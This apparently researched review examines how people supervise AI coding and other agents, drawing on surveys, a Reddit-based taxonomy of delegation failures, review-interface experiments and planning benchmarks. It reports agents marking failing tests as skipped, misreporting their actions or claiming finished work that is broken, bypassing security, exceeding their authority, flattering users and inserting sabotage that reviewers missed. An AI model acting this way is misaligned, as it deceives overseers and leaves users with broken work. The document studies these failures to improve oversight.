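A quick calculation suggests that approving without close review is partly a personal habit. If developers' choices for the seven types of action were independent, about 81% would approve at least one type this way, even if every type had the lowest rate, 21% (1 − 0.79⁷). The real figure is 64%, so the same people must often be doing it for several types.

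Developers who review code carefully might not review an agent's actions as carefully. They can read code after the agent has written it and return to it later, but an approval prompt interrupts other work, and they have to predict what an action will do before it happens. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. A diff may give them something concrete to check, or the same people may be careful about both. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

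Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. They may watch the agent instead, as Anthropic believes its experienced users do. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch the output and intervene when needed, but Wu and colleagues don't establish whether these are the same developers who skip the prompts.

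Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because people who give agents riskier work both hear about more problems and face more approval prompts. Learning about an incident is unlikely to make people careless.

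### Less work, more concentration

Most developers said that agents reduce their workload (83%) and the mental effort of tasks (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this many demanding activities. Both can be true if agents take over the routine parts of a job and leave people with more of the difficult judgments.

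Developers found it most demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written (59%), track changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and work without knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Agents' own reports aren't enough to confirm that the work is complete and correct, since 41% of developers often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up.

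Half of the developers surveyed agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to agree (a weak correlation of 0.24), but the survey can't show which causes which.

Wu and colleagues then asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four categories:

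| What developers want | Share of answers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 66% | Correct work that fits the project, and self-checking |
| Observable agents | 35% | A record of actions and reasons, and questions instead of guesses |
| Bounded agents | 34% | Adjustable permissions, security safeguards, protection of sensitive data |
| Reversible actions | 19% | Ways to limit or undo damage |

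An answer could fit several categories, and 59% of the answers included at least one of the last three. Developers mentioned observability and limits less often when asked what they would most like to fix or add. Of the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy and 12% when asked about improvements. The figures for reliability were almost the same, at 64% and 61%. The improvement question asked for only one thing, which explains part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that people accept a less observable agent while they supervise it closely, but want more control before they supervise it less.

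### Finished tasks that still break expectations

Users usually tell an agent what result they want, but they also expect it to work in a certain way. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent departs from those expectations. The study excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the work.

An agent can therefore complete a task and still fail in this way. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped, so they no longer failed but the program was no better. Other users approved a plan and found that the agent had followed a different one, or asked for advice on a text and got a rewrite. A result can also be correct but cost far more than the task was worth. A benchmark that checks only the final result would count many of these runs as successes. Mittal and colleagues cite research by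 Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regret delegating a task when the agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the result as successful.

To find such failures, the researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed the categories by reading posts, with a language model suggesting ones they had missed, and then had a model classify the whole collection. It found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups:

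| Group | Share of reported failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%); costs too much (9.1%); stops too early (4.5%) |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction (13.0%); departs from the plan (11.5%); plans unwanted work (1.8%); keeps to an outdated plan (0.5%) |
| False accounts | 17.3% | Misreports its actions (10.3%), its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
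| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Does work outside the task (7.5%); takes serious steps without asking (4.2%); bypasses security (1.3%); asks needlessly (1.2%); exceeds its role (0.8%); delegates too much to other agents (0.6%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Is overconfident (3.6%); gives in to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flatters or apologises too much (1.3%); rates its own work too highly (0.5%) |
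| Private information | 2.5% | Exposes data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Gaming a check | 1.9% | Passes a check without achieving its purpose |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. In a test against human judgments, about 95% of the failures the classifier reported were real, but it found only about two thirds of all real failures. Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents now follow instructions better, so people give them larger tasks, where they can waste more time and money. But because the shares add up to 100%, a drop in complaints about instructions and plans would raise the other shares even if the number of other complaints stayed the same.

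The researchers surveyed 73 regular users of agents, most of them in software or research, to find out which failures people experience. They first asked participants to describe a failure from memory. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Every category was familiar to at least one person. Excessive flattery or apology, for example, was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

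How often people had experienced a category of failure was almost uncorrelated with its share of Reddit complaints (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the individual rates are rough, but the result is still a reason not to rank failures by how much people complain about them. It also shows that people answer surveys more fully when given concrete examples.

Participants tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Bypassing security and exposing private information ranked highest for severity. Only one of 14 people reported a leak of private information, but others may have had leaks they didn't know about. Participants' expectations about what is hard to notice are opinions, not measurements of what people catch, but if they are right, a supervisor who relies on noticing trouble will miss many of the worst failures.

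The most common longer-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies described by people who had experienced the failure. They tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to check more by hand after it gave a false account. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix personally and now reads the diff before saving any work, because the agent's summary wasn't enough. That participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure generally considered it less serious than people who had only imagined it did, perhaps because they had already found a way to deal with it.

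### Supervision outside programming

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the sample for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviews cover AI use in general, so many of the examples don't involve long agent runs, but they show how people check AI's work when there is no test to run.

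Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes a chief investment officer who discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Such a forecast can be useless even if its arithmetic is correct. Programmers can check code at least partly by running it, but finding this error required someone who knew that the assumptions no longer held.

Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together. Juniors used to develop judgment partly by drafting documents, some of which AI can now write. Joint review takes two people's time instead of one's, but it also trains juniors to review AI drafts themselves.

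Users can also pass the work of checking AI output to somebody else. A few heavy users sent colleagues long AI-generated messages, including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. Huxiu reports that interviewees called these "Claude grenades". Each message took the sender only seconds, but the recipients had to work out what it meant and whether it was right. Measuring only the sender's time would miss most of this work.

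Supervision can be even harder for people without technical training. A quality inspector with no programming experience built a program to monitor filtration rates at a chemical plant, and learned from Claude that the language was called Python. The inspector probably knows better than most programmers whether a filtration rate looks wrong, but may not be able to tell whether the code is safe or easy to maintain. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard in a similar way, but dropped the idea after working out the costs.

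Faisal reports that some companies moved staff to work that models can't do well enough, such as code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions. This work now has to keep up with much faster production, just as code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. The interviews don't show how common these arrangements are. People may also hide how they use AI. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time it saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs.

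### Stated and logged reasons for stepping in

People's reasons for stepping in seem to differ between the survey and the usage logs. In the survey, 65% of developers said they intervene when an agent misreads the task or heads in the wrong direction. In Anthropic's logs, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive.

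Most of the difference probably arises because the survey counts people, who can each choose several reasons, while the logs count interruptions, each assigned to a single category. Suppose every developer interrupts an agent ten times a month, nine times because it is slow and once because it has misread the task. In a survey, 100% of them could truthfully say that they step in over misread tasks, but misread tasks would account for only 10% of the interruptions in the logs.

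The methods also cover different events. Anthropic's figures include only stops during a turn, but a developer asked about intervention may also think of corrections made after the agent has finished, which are much more common. Developers may make these corrections because the agent misread the task, but not because it was slow, since it is no longer running.

A user and a model that classifies transcripts can also label the same interruption differently. Suppose an agent edits the wrong customer table, and the user stops it and types the name of the right one. The user may remember that the agent misunderstood the task. The model could classify the interruption as missing context, because the user supplied a fact. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the second suggests that the instructions were incomplete.

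Memory probably adds to the difference, because people remember a run that went badly wrong more easily than a dozen times they stopped an agent for being slow. The survey's list of reasons must have reminded people of some they would have forgotten, but not of how often each had happened. Logs are therefore better evidence than surveys of how common a reason is, though surveys show more about how people understand what went wrong.

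In the survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to stop when instructions are ambiguous. In the logs, 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of stops, so the gap between them doesn't show that Claude asks too rarely. An agent could ask about every ambiguous instruction and still stop more often for other reasons.

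In both developers' own accounts and the logs, people step in more often to correct an agent's direction than to prevent something dangerous. About a third of developers gave a risky command as a reason for stepping in, and preventing harm was not among the most common reasons in the logs. Dangerous actions may be rare, but neither method can count the ones that nobody noticed.

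## Experiments in which people supervise agents

In an experiment, researchers know which plans or answers are wrong, often because they planted the mistakes themselves (seeded errors), so they can count the mistakes that supervisors miss. They can also give a tool to only some participants, which makes it easier to tell what effect the tool has. The main drawback is that the tasks are short. Most of those below took minutes, and few took longer than half an hour.

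### Editing a plan before the agent runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing with 248 people from Prolific. Each person used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. About half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, and the others had to accept the plan. In each half, some approved or corrected every action and the rest let the assistant run by itself.

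The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the plan covered every requirement and detail. The ranges in the table include the groups with and without control over the actions.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct results, original plan | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
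| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing made all three perfect plans worse on average, and improved only the currency plan. That plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant always left one out. Splitting the step fixed this, but few participants realized it was necessary. For the alarms, editing also significantly lowered the share of correct results. Editing probably did slightly more harm than these results show, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

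Deletions may explain some of it, because the assistant may need details that look superfluous to a reader. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, and one complained that the plans were far too detailed.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest as a test of agents, because it used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, and current agents can take many actions for one step of a plan. It also gave participants little chance to help. The assistant had the same task description as they did, and it contained everything that mattered, so participants could only repair the plan and had no knowledge of their own to add. In the database example, by contrast, the developer knew that the old times were London times, which the agent could not have discovered by planning more carefully.

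People did have such knowledge in the experiment that *Cocoa* (2024) describes, in which 16 researchers worked on open questions from their own projects between October and December 2024. They used two systems for about 25 minutes each: an ordinary chat with an agent, and a document in which the researcher and the agent shared an editable plan. The researcher could assign each step of the plan to themselves or the agent, and run the steps one at a time.

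The researchers edited about a third of the 86 steps, added 12 and deleted four. They rated the shared plan as easier to steer than the chat (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), and spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54% when using the chat. But they rated the two systems equally useful, and nobody independently measured the quality of the results. The experiment is good evidence that people like to control a plan, but it doesn't show that their changes improved the research.

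*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which people can edit an agent's plan, take over its web browser and approve risky actions. Running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the system completed 30.3% of 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. It completed 51.9% with help from a language model that played the user and had a human-written solution plan.

The paper calls this a lower bound on the value of human help, because real users can step in at any time. But real users rarely have a written solution. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent gave none. This alone could account for most of the gain of 21.6 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about the value of editing plans.

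### Wrong plans that look right

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the faulty plans, the same share that trusted the perfect ones. All the plans were neatly structured and covered most of the request, which may be why people couldn't tell which were faulty. Editing the plans didn't help people judge them.

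Trusting a faulty plan was sometimes reasonable. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the assistant usually got the right result from it. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency plan, which never worked without editing. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

A newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), tested whether prompts can make people more critical. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and finished drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to consider what would happen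 if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. The fourth group only clicked a button to proceed.

The people who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful.

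Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their further analysis casts doubt on this. When they adjusted for the tasks and for differences between people, the assumption prompt appeared to cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half compared with no prompt. Tasks with errors also appeared easier to judge than those without, the opposite of the unadjusted result. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally swapped correct and wrong verdicts. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for either prompt.

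Even experienced developers make this mistake, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In the study by He and colleagues, about a third of the runs with a top-scoring plan still ended in a wrong result. For example, the plan for the Japan trip was perfect, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people approve or correct each action raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, but most of them still let the wrong itinerary through.

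### Three ways of summarising an agent's record

If a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result, people have to check what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how to present an agent's record so that people can check it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of using agents.

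In the opening study, participants ran three web tasks at once in Magentic-UI, which lists each action with an explanation and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the prices didn't come from the official website but trusted them anyway. The paper *Magentic-UI* draws on the same sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

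Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries:

- The Flowchart was a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- The Citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with links to screenshots.
- The Specification was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

In the next study, participants used each summary to judge three finished answers from an agent running on GPT-4o. Two of the answers were wrong. Participants could also open the full record.

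| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification did best but took the longest. The percentages for wrong answers are rough because each is based on only 23 verdicts (39% is nine and 65% is 15). Each summary also had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty.

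Participants' explanations give a more convincing reason to be wary of flowcharts. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still misread a page, and a diagram of the process leaves out that kind of detail. People also felt lost when they couldn't see the process, though. They went back to the full record eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation summary.

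### Faster checks that found no more errors

The researchers therefore combined the checklist with the full record in a new interface. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about five minutes per answer. They used the new interface for four answers and the ordinary record for the other four. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

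The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between the averages in units of standard deviation. Values around 0.2 are small and values above 0.8 are large.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
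| Time per answer when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

When people found an error, they found it 15% faster with the new interface, but they did not find more errors. The published averages imply that participants detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers both with the ordinary record and with the new interface. Right verdicts rose slightly, from 35 to 37 out of 48, because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

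Under the square-root rule for checking intervals, making checks faster helps, but less than making them more accurate. If each check catches 54% of errors, making checks 15% faster lowers the total overhead by about 8%. Raising the catch rate to 80% would lower it by about 25%.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who had missed an error were more confident with the new interface, and a confident person has less reason to look again. The checklist's green ticks may be one cause. The researchers annotated the record by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A checklist verified by an independent program or model might do better.

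All of these estimates are uncertain because the study had 12 participants. Only the confidence interval for missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest could have hidden a difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. Someone supervising a long run usually can't redo the work to check it.

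### Deciding when to step in

Interruptions are harder to score, because people may not agree on when to interrupt. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators with the same instructions marked where someone should interrupt a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. Their agreement was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed even less on whether the agent should ask for clarification.

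This is only one run, so the exact figure means little. But we should expect some disagreement, because two sensible people can estimate the drawbacks and benefits of stopping very differently. It is therefore better to judge an interruption by what happened afterwards than by whether an expert would have stopped at the same point.

Two robot experiments give some evidence of what makes people step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to failure. Novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. A coding agent that is deleting the wrong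 records shows no such sign, because it is making steady progress.

Stepping in at a good time is also not enough if the correction is poor. In *Q-OIL*, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by what the robot had learned by the end of training. Steering a robot by hand is a different skill from telling an agent what to change, so these percentages won't apply to agents. But a well-timed correction to an agent can also be poor, and experiments that record only when people interrupt don't measure this.

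*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. An agent handled certain routine chats for 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it while answering other customers. They could take over a chat whenever they wanted, and an algorithm also handed chats to them when it detected a problem. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

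Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But customers gave much lower ratings to the routine chats that the agent could handle. Human intervention kept up the quality when the algorithm passed on a technical problem that the agent couldn't solve. It helped less when the algorithm passed on a chat because the customer was angry, and in those chats workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. When workers took over on their own initiative, before the customer became too frustrated, they made more effort and the ratings fell less.

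This suggests that stepping in early helps, but the experiment randomised only who had the agent, not when people took over. Workers may have taken over chats that were easier to save. Pay could also explain some of the low effort, because workers earned a quality bonus on their other chats but apparently not on the routine ones. The agent is more than two years old, and the average chat lasted under eight minutes.

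In the other chats, workers with an agent switched away from their own customers less often and spent less time away from them, a benefit that a study of the agent alone would have missed. Across all chats, service became faster and quality did not change materially.

### Supervising several agents at once

Developers also divide their attention, but often between several agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who regularly work with several agents at once. Eight typically ran three at a time. The developers mostly started another agent because they were waiting for the first, and they often didn't notice when one stalled or needed an answer.

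They are not typical users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied, compared with about 11% of users inside OpenAI.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which adds three things to a developer's existing tools. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same files. A log records what each agent has done, and a dashboard shows which agents are working, finished or waiting for input.

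Sixteen developers from the same company tested ParallelPilot, nearly all of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes to complete six tasks on a different project with GitHub Copilot alone. Half the developers started with ParallelPilot. Some tasks affected the same file, and one depended on another. Developers rated their experience from 1 to 7.

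| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
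| Interventions successfully redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. The other differences were, except for the number of developers who finished, which the researchers didn't test.

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot than without it. Those who completed all six tasks both with and without it took 12.4 minutes instead of 15.9, which is about 28% more tasks per minute. Much of the 63% therefore comes from people who struggled to finish without the tool. The tool also came with a five-minute video about planning and separating parallel work, so part of the benefit may be due to the advice. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would make the measured difference smaller.

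A more serious limitation is that developers didn't have to review or merge any code. The researchers compared the reported completions with recordings and the resulting code, but only as a light check that the changes existed. A developer who completes six tasks in 14 minutes may have left several bugs in the code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. At companies where human review is already the bottleneck, completing tasks faster may only lengthen the queue for review.

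In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most of the delay came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. The ParallelPilot dashboard made it much easier to notice agents that had stopped, raising participants' ratings by 2.56 points. Their ratings of how well they could redirect an agent rose by only 0.19 points, though sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. To redirect an agent, a developer needs to understand what it has done wrong, and a status display doesn't contain that information. One of the two developers who didn't prefer ParallelPilot worried about losing control and reported "not thinking as hard" about the details.

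### From short tasks to runs of many hours

Short experiments work well for comparing two displays or two prompts, because every participant sees the same errors and the researchers can count the misses. The absolute numbers are harder to apply to long runs. In the GPT-5 study, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers even though finding errors was their only job and each answer took about four minutes. A supervisor who is also doing other work will probably pay less attention. But a supervisor usually knows the project, while these participants were judging answers to other people's questions.

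A long run also gives people several chances to find the same error. If each check caught 54% of errors independently, four checks would catch 96%. But if an error looks plausible, the same person may accept it every time, and four checks may catch few more errors than one. No experiment here had people check the same work repeatedly, so it is unknown which case is closer to the truth. In the aquarium task, different people overlooked the same invented price, which suggests that repeated checks may add little.

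People also delegate differently once an agent is no longer new to them. In the 90-minute session with Cocoa, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven participants then used it for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, writing and close reading. The first session alone would have been a misleading guide to which work people want to delegate.

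Twenty minutes is also too short for the most damaging kind of mistake to develop. In *ParallelPilot*, nobody had to return to an agent the next morning, or discover after five hours that all the later work depended on a bad early decision. Developers said that ParallelPilot's logs helped them resume a task, but they had been away from it for only minutes.

Finally, errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be with a reliable agent. Half of the answers in the GPT-5 study were wrong. If only one in 50 were wrong, a person who spent 221 seconds on each answer would need about three hours to reach one wrong answer. At the same detection rate, catching one would take nearly six hours.

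## How well AI systems plan, check and interrupt by themselves

People who checked a GPT-5 agent's answers missed 11 of the 24 wrong ones. The case for having another AI system do the checking depends on how many errors that system would miss, and the case for having one plan or interrupt also depends on how well it does compared with people. Researchers have tested AI systems on all three tasks, but few of the tests compared people and models under the same conditions.

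### Planning experiments

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 24 human experts and 20 models plan experiments for eight AI research problems. They also published a sample problem that they didn't use, in which the goal is to choose the best training text for a small language model from a pool ten times as large as the model needs.

The planner, human or AI, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The planner then designs the next experiment. Every planner gets the same coding agent, so none can win by writing better code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 (a chip widely used for AI) or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

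Jaffe and Sherburn measure how little computing a planner needs to reach a given result. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so they compare them at the lower of the two final scores:

efficiency = expert's computing hours to reach that score / model's computing hours to reach that score

The attempt with the lower final score counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its efficiency is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's efficiency is 10/40 = 0.25. The model's overall efficiency is calculated by taking the geometric mean over six runs per task, and then over the tasks. This measure does not count anything a model achieves beyond the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the results into expert units.

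In the table, a final result of 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Planner | Efficiency (95% confidence interval) | Final result | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
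| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 | 45.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 | 32.6 | 0.6 |

An efficiency of 2.3 is equivalent to matching the expert's final result after about 17 of the 40 hours. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the expert because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a small lead in score can correspond to a long lead in time. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results double about every 15 months. Efficiency matters more to a company short of computing power, while the final result matters more to someone who wants the best possible answer.

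The comparison is fairly generous to the experts, since it compares their best attempt on each task with a model's average. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and were paid to read up on the subject for four to 16 hours beforehand. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test doesn't show whether a person working with Opus 5.5 would do better than Opus 5.5 alone.

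The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was more than chance variation. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Choosing the question

TasteVal gives the planner a fixed question and a quick, reliable score, both of which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this version, and their efficiency might have fallen too.

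Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to testing how well a model chooses research questions. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, so a model with a researcher's judgment would still get about a quarter of the pairs wrong. With so few pairs, a model would have to score above about 60% to do clearly better than guessing. The preferences are also opinions about research that nobody had done yet, and a commenter on LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

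Smaller decisions within a project are easier to judge, because the result is soon known. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and had models propose a next step after seeing only the earlier part of the session. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, this is evidence that models are improving, but not that they usually choose better than people.

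### Framing, execution and feedback

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 long tasks, such as training a better model or making a program faster. The agents did everything themselves, including the coding, and had two to 12 hours per task. A program scored the versions they saved along the way, and Li and colleagues calculated three measures from the record:

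- Solution framing is high if the agent finds a good solution early. It combines the best scores so far in the early, middle and late parts of the run.
- Execution is high if the agent's changes run and give correct results, with a deduction for failed builds along the way.
- Feedback control is high if the agent ends with its best result and recovers quickly when a change makes things worse.

| Model | Final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
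|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

The framing and execution columns use different scales, so higher execution scores don't necessarily mean that agents execute better than they frame. An agent's framing score can't exceed the scores it reaches on the task, so a hard task lowers it even if the agent picks the best approach at once. The execution score only requires each change to work. Comparisons between models are safer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same framing score and almost the same final score, but GPT-5.5 is better at execution and Gemini is better at feedback control.

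Even that lead in feedback control is doubtful. Gemini saved only 2.5 scored versions per run on average, compared with ten for GPT-5.5, so it had few setbacks to recover from. After the setbacks it did have, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5.

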